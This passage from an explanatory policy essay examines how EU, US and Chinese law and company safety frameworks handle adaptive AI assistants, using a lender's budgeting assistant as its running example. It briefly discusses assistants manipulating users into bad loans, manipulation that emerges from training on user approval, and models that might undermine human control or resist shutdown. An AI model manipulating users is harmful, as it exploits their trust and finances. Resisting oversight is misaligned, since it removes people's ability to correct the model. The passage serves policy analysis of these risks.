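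The borrower can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the lender must then stop. The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. This limit probably doesn't apply to a persuasive assistant, because the borrower still makes the decision, however much the assistant influenced it.

The GDPR also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a test before release. An operator must assess the likely effects of high-risk data processing before it begins, and review the assessment when the risk changes. Adding a new source of memory, such as email, could change the risk. However, the assessment can be a written analysis, and it does not have to measure, for example, how many more people take out a bad loan when the assistant has information about them.

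People can demand that an operator erase their data when, for example, the operator no longer needs it or they withdraw the consent on which its use relied. There are exceptions, such as records that another law requires the operator to keep. The right to erasure clearly covers a note, and it should also cover an adapter trained on one customer's messages, since the adapter exists only because of that customer. Erasure is harder to apply to shared weights, because they hold no separate record to delete and retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive.

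European regulators disagree about whether shared weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so the right to erasure applies to a model's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded instead that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant, and that authorities must judge this case by case. In serious cases, the authorities can order a company to delete a model.

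The Board's approach is more convincing for models that learn from users, since researchers have repeatedly extracted personal details from trained models. California went further in 2025, when its privacy law began to explicitly include personal information held in AI systems that can output it, but neither approach makes the information easier to remove.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical-device law has more developed rules for software that changes. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits, including the combined effect of the changes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application,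 as long as it follows the protocol.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. The approved version detects 90% of strokes and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans. The plan allows the company to retrain the software on new scans if neither figure gets worse.

| Proposed version | Strokes detected | False alarms | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on scans from two more hospitals | 93% | 9% | Release it under the plan |
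| Retrained on scans from a newer machine | 94% | 12% | Keep the approved version |
| Retrained to find tumours as well | 90% | 10% | Apply for a new approval |

The second version detects the most strokes, but the plan still rules it out, so the company can't decide afterwards that more false alarms are acceptable. The third version fails because finding tumours is a new purpose that the plan never covered.

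A plan for the budgeting assistant could allow weekly adapter updates from a user's own messages, with the release tests as its protocol. The assistant would need a new approval to learn from loan sales or read the user's email. Success would be hard to measure because, while doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke, no similar record shows whether an assistant manipulated someone. Measuring manipulation takes a large trial, so a regulator could require one only occasionally and would have to rely on simpler checks in between.

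Approving each component separately can also miss effects on the whole system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update to the first system, made under an approved plan, improves its accuracy for elderly patients, but the alarm system may get worse because its makers tested it with the old estimates. An assistant's model, memory software and adapters depend on one another in the same way, so a plan for updating any one of them should include tests of all three together.

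### What the companies have promised

The large AI companies also publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. It told Axios that it had developed new evaluations, including tests with human participants like those in its manipulation study (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

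The definition covers influence "over the course of interactions", which could include months of conversation with an assistant that has memory. But its baseline for harm is a world without generative AI, so it does not isolate what adaptation adds. The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm, but this category is a poor fit for manipulation that emerges from training on users' approval.

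Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework added a lower level of concern, for harm that is significant but not severe. The company set such levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. It also recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of a manipulative model's weights, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

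Google DeepMind tests a new model before its first external release. It fully tests later versions only if they have gained meaningful abilities that could undermine the case that the model's risk is acceptable. It checks for such gains after further training, so notes that build up in a user's account would not trigger a check. Its assessments do try to anticipate the systems that others will build with a model, and monitoring after release could reveal problems. frontierrisk (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version of the framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

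OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the first version, in 2023, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for it in 2024. OpenAI chose instead to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual influence on beliefs meets the last condition less clearly than a biological attack does.

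OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the $75 billion in scam-linked cryptocurrency that Gressel and colleagues cite would fall short. An AI system could therefore make fraud considerably worse without coming near the threshold. OpenAI can reply that its other policies are meant for such cases. In *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, for example, it tells customers not to use its services for the manipulation that Article 5 bans. But that is a condition of use, not a test that a model has to pass before release.

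Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because the company thought persuasion was not yet well enough understood. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Like OpenAI, Meta considered only catastrophic outcomes that would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

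These companies have a reasonable case for reserving their strictest measures for the worst outcomes, because none of the experiments described earlier found manipulation on close to that scale. But Anthropic's reason for waiting is weaker now that Google DeepMind has shown that developers can measure manipulation in thousands of people. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which requires them to assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation even where their own frameworks leave it out.

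### Companion chatbots

Some newer laws specifically cover chatbots that form relationships with people. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalise conversations and keep the user engaged. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human and must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law does not restrict how the companion uses the retained information.

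California's companion law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds extra protection for minors. An early version would also have banned operators from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, but legislators removed that provision.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that came much closer to addressing the borrower's problem. They would have barred humanlike chat services from using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and would have let users delete their conversations. The ban did not depend on significant harm. A rule this broad would be easier to apply to the lender's assistant than Article 5, but it would also give officials wide discretion to decide what counts as an unreasonable decision.

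### What the lender can still leave undone

A lender that released its assistant in the EU in December 2026 would have to tell users the assistant was an AI, process their data lawfully and avoid banned forms of manipulation. If the assistant only recommended loans, no AI rule would require the lender to test it with a year of notes, compare its effects with and without memory, or test it again as the notes built up.

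CERRE would caution against closing this gap by treating every new use of a general assistant as a high-risk product. It argues that a low threshold could turn many ordinary businesses into regulated providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. A shop whose assistant stores customers' shoe sizes should not have to run a trial with 8,000 volunteers. But the lender earns a commission on a decision that could leave someone in debt for years, and it holds private information about why that person might agree. A rule limited to assistants that combine a memory, a financial interest and a high-stakes decision would cover the lender but not the shoe shop.
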